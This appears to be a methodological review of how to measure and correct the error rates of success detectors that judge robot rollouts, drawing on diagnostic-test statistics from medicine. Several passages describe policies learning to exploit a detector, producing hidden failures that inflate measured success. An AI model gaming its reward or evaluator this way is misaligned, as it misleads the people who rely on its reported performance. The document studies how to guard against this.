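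FailBench provides evidence that real detectors share errors. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the two best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it, both misjudged 27% of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged. That figure would be about 14% if their errors were independent and equally common on successes and failures. Two of the thirteen detectors answered "failure" to nearly everything, and the other eleven all misjudged the same 59 attempts. Independent errors would almost never produce even one such attempt. Some of the 59 may be mislabelled, but the detectors' agreement cannot show which.

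Early and late versions of a policy may be unsuitable as the two populations. Their success rates differ, as needed, but training the policy can also change the detector's error rates, which are assumed to be the same in both.

### What counts as success?

A label can also look wrong because the labeller and the detector use different definitions of success. Navasardyan and colleagues combined sources that define success differently.

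| Source | When an attempt counts as a success |
|---|---|
| RH20T | The operator rated it 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 9 |
| BotFails | No frame of the video has an "anomaly" label |
| PhAIL | The recorded outcome is a success, and running out of time is a failure |
| RoboReward | The final state meets every requirement, however long it took |
| SimplerEnv | The simulator's goal condition is met |

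A robot that drops a cup, picks it up again and puts it in the right place would succeed under RoboReward's definition but could fail under BotFails's. A robot may also stack a block and then knock it off as the arm withdraws, which counts as a success only if the block doesn't have to be in place at the end. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts end in success and another 10 succeed only briefly. If the labels count all 60 as successes, a detector that judges the final state perfectly has a measured sensitivity of 83% (50/60).

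Near-completions raise a similar question. Suppose a policy completes the task in 40 of 100 attempts, nearly completes it in 20 and clearly fails in 40. A detector accepts all the completions, half the near-completions and none of the clear failures.

| Treatment of near-completions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 100% | 83% |
| Count as successes | 83% | 100% |
| Leave out | 100% | 100% |

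FailBench left unclear cases out of several of its sources. Excluding such cases can make a test look more accurate, and Kohn and colleagues describe what may be an example in studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two studies that may have excluded unclear scans found a sensitivity of 100% and a combined specificity of 95%. A third study, which made the doctor give a verdict on every scan, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

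A simulator's goal condition avoids some of these problems because it is exact and does not depend on a camera. But its threshold can be too fine for an observer to see. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, success meant opening the drawer by at least 54 mm, so 53 mm counted as failure. An automatic check can also fail to match the instruction, as Dong and colleagues found for some computer tasks. People can judge what an instruction was meant to achieve, but they cannot see a hidden gap, and they may disagree about vague instructions. In one FailBench attempt, the robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's written reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or only at it, and left this unresolved, but its final answer was "success".

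Some sources do not document how they checked their labels. Navasardyan and colleagues found no record of human verification for the Robometer recordings, so they reviewed all 257 eligible clips themselves before choosing 120. Without such a review, we can't predict whether label errors would raise or lower a detector's score. Independent human mistakes would usually lower it, while errors in labels from a model similar to the detector could raise it.

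## How should thresholds be set and success rates corrected?

After measuring a detector's error rates against sound labels, researchers still have to choose the score at which it accepts a rollout. If they use the detector to evaluate a policy, they also have to estimate the true success rate from the share of rollouts it accepts. Both steps use the measured error rates, so both can go wrong when training changes those rates.

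### What a stricter threshold gains and loses

*VLAW* used 40 hand-labelled attempts to compare its detector's plain yes-or-no answer with the stricter rule it adopted, which requires a "yes" probability above 0.8.

| | Plain answer | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted (of 22) | 15 | 10 |
| Failures accepted (of 18) | 8 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 68% | 45% |
| Specificity | 56% | 89% |
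| Youden's J | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 83% |

The stricter threshold removed six false acceptances but also five true ones. That was probably worthwhile here because the detector was filtering synthetic rollouts from a world model, a network that generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to. The world model produced 500 rollouts per task in each round, so discarding a success wasted only some computation, while accepting a failure gave the policy a bad example to imitate.

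The policy's average success rate on five real-robot tasks rose from 46% to 87% over two rounds. None of the comparison runs used the plain answer, so how much the threshold contributed to this gain is unknown. The 89% specificity is also imprecise because it is based on only 18 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 97%.

### The cost-based rule

Let π be the policy's true success rate, $c_{FA}$ the cost of a false acceptance and $c_{FR}$ the cost of a false rejection. Suppose a rollout gets the score $s$, and let $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ be the frequencies of that score among successes and among failures. Accepting every rollout with this score costs $(1-\pi) f_0(s)\, c_{FA}$ on average, and rejecting them costs $\pi f_1(s)\, c_{FR}$. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

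$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FR}}$$

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio of the score. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a cut-off on this ratio minimizes the expected loss for any weighting of the two errors and gives the highest sensitivity for any given false-positive rate.

Equivalently, the rule accepts a rollout if the rollout's probability of being a success exceeds $c_{FA}/(c_{FA}+c_{FR})$. If a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, for instance, the threshold is 0.8.

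The table applies the rule to an invented detector. Its scores follow two normal curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures, and a threshold halfway between their peaks gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| True success rate | Ratio needed, equal costs | Sensitivity / specificity | Ratio needed, false acceptance four times as costly | Sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
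| 5% | 19 | 55% / 99.2% | 76 | 34% / 99.9% |
| 20% | 4 | 77% / 97% | 16 | 58% / 99.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 90% / 90% | 4 | 77% / 97% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 97% / 77% | 1 | 90% / 90% |

As the policy improves, the best threshold becomes more lenient. At a 5% success rate, with false positives and false negatives weighted equally, the best threshold rejects nearly half of the successes but raises the positive predictive value from 32% to 79%.

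A fixed cut-off on the detector's output probability does not make this adjustment. Suppose a developer has calibrated the probabilities on equal numbers of successes and failures, and that false positives and false negatives are equally bad. The right cut-off is then 95% for a policy that succeeds 5% of the time and 20% for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

All of this assumes that the score distributions for successes and failures stay the same. If most of the failures that remain after training look like successes, a high score becomes weaker evidence of success, and the threshold may have to rise even though the policy has improved.

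### What maximizing J assumes

Many researchers choose the threshold with the highest Youden's J. For the invented detector, this means accepting any score with a likelihood ratio above 1, so sensitivity and specificity are both 90% in every row of the table.

Maximizing Youden's J matches the cost-based rule only if $c_{FA}/c_{FR}$ equals $\pi/(1-\pi)$. This implies that a false acceptance is one nineteenth as bad as a false rejection at a 5% success rate, and four times as bad at 80%. Few users would choose costs that change in this way. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* makes the same objection for medical tests and recommends that researchers state their cost ratio. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* gives a generalized index that includes the cost ratio, sensitivity + $R$ × specificity, where $R$ is the right-hand side of the cost-based rule.

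The best threshold can depend heavily on how missed cases are weighted against false alarms. For one autism-screening model in *Label leakage unmasked*, the best threshold was 0.48 when the two errors counted equally and 0.02 when a missed case counted ten times as much. The lower threshold raised sensitivity from 50% to 100% and reduced the positive predictive value from 61% to 41%.

### Decision curves

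People often cannot name an exact cost ratio. Decision-curve analysis, which medical statisticians introduced in 2006, instead compares tests over a range of ratios. It starts from a threshold probability $p_t$, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to treat. For a success detector, $p_t$ is the lowest chance of success at which the user would accept a rollout. The net benefit of a test on $n$ cases is

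$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The factor $p_t/(1-p_t)$ is the cost ratio $c_{FA}/c_{FR}$, so the threshold with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the axes of a decision curve "benefit" and "preference". A test is worth using if it has a higher benefit than every alternative, including treating everyone and treating no one, across the range of reasonable preferences.

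Ordinary accuracy measures may not be enough to make such a choice. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, one with a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but less accurate probabilities. A doctor can't tell from either fact which model leads to better decisions about biopsies.

Here is the net benefit of *VLAW*'s two thresholds, multiplied by 40 so that it counts attempts.

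| Cost of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection | Accept everything | Plain answer | "Yes" above 0.8 | Accept nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.5 | 13 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | −50 | −17 | 2 | 0 |

The plain answer is best only when the cost ratio is between 0.70 and 0.83. Below that range, it is better to keep every attempt. The stricter threshold is best from 0.83 to 5, and above 5 it is better to use none of the attempts.

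These limits apply to the sample, in which 55% of attempts succeeded. If 87% had succeeded and the error rates had been the same, keeping every attempt would have been best unless a false acceptance did at least 3.8 times as much harm as a false rejection. A filter that helps a weak policy can therefore be worse than no filter once the policy is good.

### Costs in reward, filtering and evaluation

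Silveira and colleagues write that the question of which diagnostic error matters more is clinical, not statistical. For a success detector, the answer depends on how the verdict is used.

When the detector's verdict is used as a reward, a false acceptance does the most harm if the policy can repeat the failure, and a false rejection does the most harm while successes are rare. The cost-based rule assigns the same cost to every false rejection, so the threshold it gives can be too strict at very low success rates unless the user raises $c_{FR}$ for them.

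When a data filter falsely rejects an example, the loss is roughly the effort needed to replace it. That effort is small for *VLAW*'s synthetic rollouts and much larger for demonstrations that a person recorded on a real robot.

In evaluation, a false acceptance and a false rejection cancel out in the total, so single errors hardly matter compared with the difference between the numbers of each. An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for that difference and should choose the threshold that makes the corrected success rate most precise. That threshold usually has a high J.

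### Recovering the true success rate

If $a$ is the share of rollouts that the detector accepts, then

$$a = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{a + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

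Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 accepts 70% of a policy's rollouts. The estimated success rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.70, or 71%. The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is Youden's J.

The formula needs error rates that hold for the policy under evaluation. If training has left failures that are harder to detect, so that specificity is really 0.50, the true success rate is 0.20/0.40, or 50%. The "corrected" figure of 71% is then slightly further from the truth than the raw 70%. Writing $\Delta$ for the drop in specificity since calibration, the error is

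$$\hat\pi - \pi = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta}{J}$$

where J is the value from calibration. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.3/0.7, or 21 points. The error could pass for progress. Suppose the policy also succeeded 50% of the time before training, when specificity was still 0.80. The detector would have accepted 55% of its rollouts, and the formula would have given the correct 50%. The evaluator would report a gain of 21 points from training that had only replaced visible failures with hidden ones.

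Specificity can vary between groups of cases. On recorded computer tasks, Sun and colleagues found that a judge's false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% when runs exceeded 16 steps, because the last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that a long task was complete. If an evaluator used the judge's error rates on short runs to correct its results on long ones, and its sensitivity was 90% on both, the corrected estimate would be 55% when the true success rate was 40%.

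### Intervals, and whether the correction is worth its labels

Much of the recent work on this correction concerns language models that grade the answers of other models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator and give a confidence interval for it. If the evaluator has $n$ unlabelled verdicts and has estimated sensitivity ($Se$) from $m_1$ labelled successes and specificity ($Sp$) from $m_0$ labelled failures, the variance is approximately

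$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{(1-\hat\pi)^2\, Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{\hat\pi^2\, Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

More rollouts shrink only the first term. In the example above, with 1,000 rollouts, 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 80%. This interval accounts for random variation in the labels and rollouts but not for a change in specificity, so it excludes the true success rate of 50%.

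They also show how to divide a labelling budget. When both error rates are low, the best ratio of failures to successes is roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \frac{1-a}{a}\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}$$

In the example, about 76 of the 200 labels would go to failures and about 124 to successes. A pilot of around ten cases of each provides the first estimates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues prove that the estimator stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test set. Their proof assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, and a shifted spectrum breaks that assumption.

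An evaluator with some human labels could also skip the detector and use the labels to count successes in a random sample of the new rollouts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when using the same labels for calibration gives a more precise estimate. For a detector with equal sensitivity and specificity, J has to be at least 0.71 for calibration to be more precise, even in the most favourable case, a true success rate of 50%. At 90% sensitivity and specificity, calibration is more precise only for success rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The best average on FailBench corresponds to a J of 0.54.

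Below that level, the correction saves labels only if the evaluator reuses one calibration set for many policies. However, reuse can bias the corrected success rates when a policy's spectrum of cases differs from that of the calibration set.

### Labelling a sample of the current rollouts

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with several alternatives, including prediction-powered inference. In that method, people label a random sample of the cases the judge grades, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error in the sample from the share it accepted overall. In the example, the detector accepts 70% of all rollouts. If it also accepts 70 of 100 sampled rollouts and people find that 50 of the 100 succeeded, the average error is 20 percentage points and the estimated success rate is 70 − 20 = 50%. The evaluator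 does not need to know the sensitivity or specificity, so a shifted spectrum causes no bias.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the detector's verdicts more weight the better they match the labels. If the verdicts are uninformative, the weight goes to zero and the estimate is the average of the labels. With unlimited unlabelled rollouts, the estimate's variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance of that average, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. At a 50% success rate, a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity makes 100 labels as informative as 278 labels alone. The detector whose specificity has dropped to 50% makes them as informative as 123.

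On real votes between pairs of chatbots, with 41 to 49 human labels per pair, the 90% intervals for PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, because the judges' J was low (0.14 to 0.46). Chen, Lu and colleagues also prove that even basic prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect.

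Their results require the labelled cases to be a random sample of the cases being graded, and they leave other situations to future work. Evaluating a robot policy after a round of training therefore means labelling new rollouts.

### Comparing two policies with one calibration set

An evaluator checking whether training helped may use the same detector error rates to correct the success rates from before and after training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that the equivalent shortcut for language models can reverse a comparison. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

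| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse because it divides any mismatch in error rates by J. Separate calibration avoided the confident wrong answer, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval also missed the true value.

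Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. A clear difference is a reason not to share calibration between the models, but failing to find one is not enough to justify sharing it. On mathematics questions, the judge's two J values could have differed by chance, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

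### When the verdicts contain no usable signal

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative whenever the detector accepts a smaller share of rollouts than its false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language-model judge to find similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers, set negative estimates to zero. The judge's false-positive rate was 3.2%, so any apparent rate below 3.2% became zero after correction. The error rates used in the correction came from a calibration set with no pairs of human reviewers, and the paper calls their transfer to such pairs "plausible but untested".

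Negative estimates will be common early in training. If a policy succeeds 1% of the time and the detector has 90% sensitivity and specificity, about a third of samples of 100 rollouts will give an estimate below zero.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automated check on a food-ordering chatbot that flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. A positive verdict here means a defect, so the equivalent success detector would accept every rollout. With no flags, the formula's numerator is specificity minus one, which is at most zero, so the estimated defect rate cannot be above zero.

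Part of the cause was the software around the judge. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the final check did not use the notes and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. Only the human review could distinguish this chatbot from one without defects, because the flags would have looked the same for both.

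## What would a sound accuracy study of a success detector look like?

Choosing a threshold and correcting a success rate both require knowing the detector's error rates. Medical researchers measure a new test's error rates in stages. They start with cheap studies of clear-cut cases, which quickly rule out useless tests, and only later study patients whose diagnosis a doctor would be unsure about.

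### From clear cases to doubtful ones

*The architecture of diagnostic research* (Sackett and Haynes, 2002) divides this work into four phases. Its example is BNP, the heart hormone, as a test for a weakly pumping left ventricle.

In phase I, researchers check whether test results differ between people known to have the disease and people known to be healthy. A British hospital group compared convenience samples of both and found that the ranges for a BNP precursor did not overlap. In phase II, researchers check whether people with a certain result are more likely to have the disease, often using the same data. A Belgian group chose the cut-off that best separated patients with severe dysfunction from healthy controls, and the test again looked excellent.

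In Phase III, researchers test patients whom a doctor suspects of having the disease. In the Phase III study of BNP, family doctors referred 126 people with suspected heart failure. Each had both the BNP blood test and an ultrasound scan of the heart, and whoever read one result did not know the other. About a third had the disease. BNP performed much worse in this group, and the researchers concluded that routine testing was unlikely to improve diagnosis. Phase IV studies compare the health of patients who get the test with that of similar patients who don't.

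Even a phase III result may hold only where the study took place. Sackett and Haynes describe data on more than 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen had a specificity of 89% in primary care but 16% on surgical wards. Family doctors had mostly referred patients with tenderness, so most ward patients without appendicitis were tender too. The sign's positive likelihood ratio fell from 8 to 1, so finding tenderness on the wards did not change the probability of appendicitis. Training a policy on a detector's verdicts can lower the detector's specificity in a similar way. Specificity does not always fall after referral, so researchers have to measure it in each setting.

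### Where published detector studies stand

| Phase | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Failures that researchers staged or edited, compared with clear successes | RoboFAC's real-robot test set, the staged failures of Guan and colleagues |
| Between II and III | Mostly natural failures, selected by outcome | FailBench |
| III | All the rollouts of a policy that the detector might have to judge | The 512 starting attempts in the drawer experiment, the main tray experiment |

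The two phase III examples took place in simulation and cover one task each.

Guan and colleagues tested whether phase II results can predict what happens in training. They staged 348 final states in a simulator, rendered each from four cameras, and measured how often a detector accepted each type of failure. They then combined these rates with the mix of failures in eight later training settings to predict each type's share of the accepted failures. The predicted and actual shares had a correlation of 0.82. However, the prediction's KL divergence from the actual shares was 0.38, slightly worse than the 0.34 for a prediction that assumed the detector accepts every type equally often. The staged failures had missed a blind spot in the tray setting, and with that setting left out, the prediction based on measured rates was the closer of the two.

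A phase III study of a detector needs no new statistics, but it does require several decisions before the robot moves.

### Fix the question and the detector first

A sound study starts with a statement of the detector's intended use, such as "to reward a peg-insertion policy on this arm, using the front and wrist cameras, from its first rollouts until it succeeds 90% of the time". The intended use determines which policies to sample and how to weigh false positives against false negatives. The study should also have an exact definition of success, such as a peg at least 10 mm deep and free of the gripper when the attempt ends.

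Next, the researchers fix the detector's setup by recording the model version, prompt, cameras, number of frames and threshold, along with a rule for answers that software cannot read as yes or no. Small changes in setup can affect the measured accuracy. In the main FailBench comparison, Gemma-4-31B-it had a balanced accuracy of 0.70 on the 100 RoboArena attempts, but it scored 0.80 when Navasardyan and colleagues ran it again with settings chosen to reduce randomness.

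A study must set the detector's threshold on different data from those it uses to measure accuracy. Sackett and Haynes point out that investigators free to choose a cut-off naturally pick the one that works best on their own patients, and the test then does worse on new ones. The same applies to prompts. The Universal Verifier for computer-use agents had lower specificity on runs its developers had not used to refine it.

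Writing the plan down in advance makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Guan and colleagues dated some of their protocols and locked others with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that no longer matches if the file is edited. They did not use a public registry, so readers have to trust them about the timing. But they reported that their prediction test failed by its own criterion, as did a test of their proposed safeguards.

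### Take the rollouts as they come

Studies of medical tests should enrol consecutive patients. The equivalent for a detector is to choose saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and keep every rollout from each until the planned number is reached, regardless of the outcome, the detector's verdict or a poor view.

The checkpoints should cover the start, middle and end of training, and researchers should choose them by training step before they know how well the policy performs. The study needs several training runs with different random seeds, because each run may end up with different failures. Researchers should use the same starting scenes at every stage so that they don't mistake a change of scene for a change in the detector's accuracy. If the detector will supply the reward, the later checkpoints must come from runs trained on that reward, since only those contain the failures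 a policy learns by exploiting the detector.

Consecutive sampling also gives meaningful predictive values, which a study that selects cases by outcome cannot. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of spinal abscess in emergency patients with back or neck pain, in which researchers selected 63 patients with an abscess and 126 without. All three classic symptoms appeared in five of the first group and one of the second, so the researchers reported a positive predictive value of 5/6, or 83%. That figure depends on their choice of two controls per case. If 1% of such patients had an abscess, the positive predictive value would be about 9%. A positive predictive value calculated from a benchmark with equal numbers of successes and failures has the same flaw.

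### Label every rollout without the verdict

The person who labels a rollout should not know the detector's verdict or the training stage. The labeller also needs better evidence than the detector has, such as footage from an extra camera or a look at the peg itself. Four of the FailBench sources recorded force or sound, which could help show whether two parts made contact.

Inspecting every scene closely takes a lot of work. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, describe a contest in which algorithms looked for breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. An expert pathologist identified the slides with an obvious tumour by eye, and all the others were checked with a chemical stain. A robotics laboratory could do the same by accepting a video label when the outcome is obvious and inspecting the scene when it isn't. The decision to inspect must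 depend only on what the labeller sees. If the detector's verdict influenced it, the study would have the problem of two reference standards described earlier.

Newman and Kohn suspect that the best algorithm in the contest, which had an AUROC of 0.994, made the same errors as the reference standard, because its training labels would have contained the same mistakes. A detector study can reduce this risk by having different people label the training data and the reference standard.

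Some outcomes will remain unclear. Researchers can keep these cases as a third group and calculate the results under the best and worst assumptions, since leaving them out usually makes a detector look more accurate than it is. RoboJev, for example, scored 93.3% on 135 user-contributed videos after its developer had left out 65 unclear ones. If that figure is plain accuracy, RoboJev judged 126 videos correctly. Its accuracy on all 200 could then be anywhere from 63%, if it was wrong on every unclear video, to 95.5%, if it was right on all of them.

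Missing verdicts need the same treatment. Navasardyan and colleagues' cropping results covered only 69 of the 100 RoboReward attempts. Guan and colleagues counted unreadable answers from commercial models as acceptances, and confirmed that counting them as rejections would not have changed the outcome of their main test of staged error rates.

### Add probes near the boundary of success

Consecutive rollouts may contain few attempts near the boundary between success and failure. Researchers can stage such attempts by varying one physical quantity, such as the depth of a peg, in small steps across the boundary. They repeat the steps in many scenes and record each final state from every camera. They can then plot how the detector's chance of accepting an attempt changes with the attempt's distance from success.

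The steps between staged positions have to be small compared with anything that could block the view. Guan and colleagues at first staged held cubes only at nominal heights of 3 and 5 cm, so they missed the region behind the 2 cm rim.

The main estimate must exclude probes because the researcher decides how many there are. Suppose a detector rejects 90% of 140 natural failures and 50% of 100 probes. The pooled specificity is 73%, and adding more probes at the same rejection rate would lower it further. This figure doesn't measure specificity on either the policy's failures or the boundary cases. If the results are reported separately, readers can use the probes to see where the detector goes wrong and the natural rollouts to judge how much this matters for the policy.

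### How many rollouts?

To estimate a proportion $p$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent cases. For a specificity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 failures. Four of the 14 FailBench sources contribute that many. A sensitivity of 0.90 needs the same number of successes, so the number of rollouts depends on the policy.

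| Policy's success rate | Rollouts for 138 failures | Rollouts for 138 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 145 | 2,760 |
| 50% | 276 | 276 |
| 90% | 1,380 | 153 |
| 99% | 13,800 | 139 |

Measuring specificity late in training takes many rollouts because failures are rare. Collecting 1,380 rollouts would take nearly three days at AutoEval's pace, and labelling them would take a person 23 hours at a minute each. Comparing two stages takes even more rollouts, because a study needs about 200 failures from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 90% to 80%.

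The formula does not work when a detector makes no errors. If the detector rejects all $n$ failures, the upper 95% limit on its false-positive rate is about $3/n$, so rejecting all of 100 failures is still compatible with a rate of 3%. Confirming the 99.5% specificity required early in training in the first worked example would take about 600 failures with no false acceptances.

Results for each type of failure are even less precise. If a detector rejected all eight FailBench assembly failures of one type, it could still accept 31% of such failures in general. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time and one type makes up a tenth of its failures, finding 30 examples of that type takes about 3,000 rollouts.

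All these numbers assume independent cases, but rollouts from the same scene or training run tend to resemble one another. With $m$ failures per scene and a correlation ρ between verdicts within a scene, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For ten failures per scene and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. This raises the number of failures needed from 138 to 262, and the number of rollouts from 1,380 to about 2,620. Adding new scenes or training runs therefore helps more than repeating the same ones.

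Guan and colleagues allowed for this clustering in their intervals. Their detector accepted none of 160 cubes held above the rim, but these came from only 40 scenes. Treating the scenes as independent gave an upper limit of 8.8% on the acceptance rate (with 97.5% confidence), whereas treating the cubes as independent would have given 2.3%. In their main experiment, hover acceptance rose by 10.3 points after refitting to all attempts, with a margin of ±5.1 points across 20 seeds. Treating all 3,356 hovers as independent would have given a margin of about ±3.2 points.

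### Can two-stage sampling save labels?

Running a detector on a stored video takes little effort compared with labeling it carefully by hand. A study can therefore run the detector on every rollout, have people label only random samples of the accepted and rejected rollouts, and correct for partial verification as described earlier.

The saving is small if the detector's verdict is the only guide. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 rollouts, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

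| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,100 | 100 |
| Rejected | 900 | 900 |

The uncertainty in specificity comes mainly from the 100 failures among the 8,200 accepted rollouts. The most efficient design therefore labels nine accepted rollouts for every rejected one, even though half of the rejected rollouts are failures. It needs about 1,245 labels, compared with 1,380 for a simple random sample and about 2,040 for labelling equal numbers of accepted and rejected rollouts.

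A second source of evidence can reduce the number of labels needed much further. Suppose a force sensor or another camera flags 820 of the accepted rollouts as doubtful, including 90 of the 100 hidden failures. In theory, the best allocation then needs only about 490 labels: 200 from the flagged rollouts, 212 from the other accepted ones and 78 from the rejected ones.

The theory is too optimistic, because the sample of 212 unflagged rollouts would usually contain no failures. Even then, there could be about 100 failures among all 7,380 unflagged rollouts, and specificity could be as low as 82%. Labelling 320 unflagged rollouts and finding no failures would raise that lower limit to 85%. This would bring the total to about 600 labels, less than half of 1,380.

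### Break the results down

The study should report the full two-by-two table for each training stage, along with error rates and counts for each type of failure and each camera view, because an overall rate doesn't show where errors are concentrated. Qwen3.8-27B accepted about 10% of the failures in two staged sets, compared with 21% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. But when Guan and colleagues tested both models on natural attempts, hovers seen from an oblique camera made up 62% of the larger model's false acceptances and 28% of the smaller one's.

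Guan and colleagues also recommend reporting, for each type of failure, both the share that the detector accepts and the number of accepted failures per attempt, because in the tray experiment the share rose while the number per attempt fell.

### What the reporting checklists require

Medical journals already have a checklist for studies of this kind, STARD 2015 (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). It has 30 items, and over 200 biomedical journals endorse it, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity*. The checklist covers what authors disclose, so a badly designed study can comply by describing its faults.

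*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD, adding or modifying 18 items after a consensus process with more than 240 participants. The new items cover where the data came from, who labelled them, how developers trained and tested the model, and whether its outputs are stored for later checks.

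Many of the 40 items in *The STARD-AI checklist* apply to success detectors unchanged, while others need new wording. Among the unchanged items, authors must state whether the cases were a consecutive, random or convenience series, and whether they chose the cut-offs in advance. They must also report who knew which results, how they handled unclear and missing results, and how they set the sample size. The results section must include a flow diagram, a cross-tabulation of verdicts against the reference standard, and accuracy estimates with their precision.

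| STARD-AI item | Equivalent for a success detector |
|---|---|
| Eligibility of participants and data | Which policies, checkpoints and rollouts qualified |
| Demographic and clinical characteristics | Robots, cameras, objects, tasks and training stages |
| Severity of disease | How far each success was from the boundary |
| Alternative diagnoses in people without the disease | Types of failure |
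| Interventions between test and reference standard | Anything that moved the objects between the last frame and the inspection |
| Match to the intended-use population | Match to the success rate and mix of failures of the policy in use |
| Algorithmic bias and fairness | Differences in error rates between robots, objects and lighting conditions |

Ethics committee approval is usually irrelevant unless the recordings show people. The adverse events item also rarely applies, because judging a stored video cannot injure anyone.

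*AUDIT-AI*, a plan for testing detectors of AI-written text, also adapts the checklist to a study without patients. It treats severity and alternative diagnoses as clinical items that do not apply, and describes the mix of texts in its collection instead. A robotics study should keep both items, because they describe the spectrum of successes and failures. It should also report what reward trained the policy and whether the detector under test supplied that reward. STARD-AI has no item for this.

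### A worked appraisal of FailBench

Authors use STARD to write up a study, and reviewers use the QUADAS tools to judge whether to believe it. QUADAS-2 has four domains: patient selection, the index test (the test under study), the reference standard, and flow and timing. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, February 2026) replaced it, and its domains are participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers assess each domain for risk of bias, and the first three also for applicability, meaning how well the study fits the reviewer's question. A version for AI is still in development, according to *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*.

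Reviewers using QUADAS-3 first state their question and describe an ideal study that would answer it. They then judge each accuracy estimate separately, since one study can contain both sound and unsound estimates. Suppose the question is how accurately Gemini 3 Flash judges rollouts from a policy in training on a low-cost tabletop arm. The ideal study would follow the protocol above. FailBench has no estimate from such a study, but its scores of 0.71 on ArmnetBench and 0.79 on BDV2Fail, a set of household recordings, can illustrate how the appraisal works.

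| Domain | ArmnetBench | BDV2Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Participants: bias | High | High |
| Participants: applicability concern | High | High |
| Index test: bias | Low | Low |
| Index test: applicability concern | Low | High |
| Target condition: bias | Low | Unclear |
| Target condition: applicability concern | Low | Unclear |
| Analysis: bias | Low | Low |

These ratings use the low, high and unclear categories of QUADAS-2, and another reviewer might differ on some of them.

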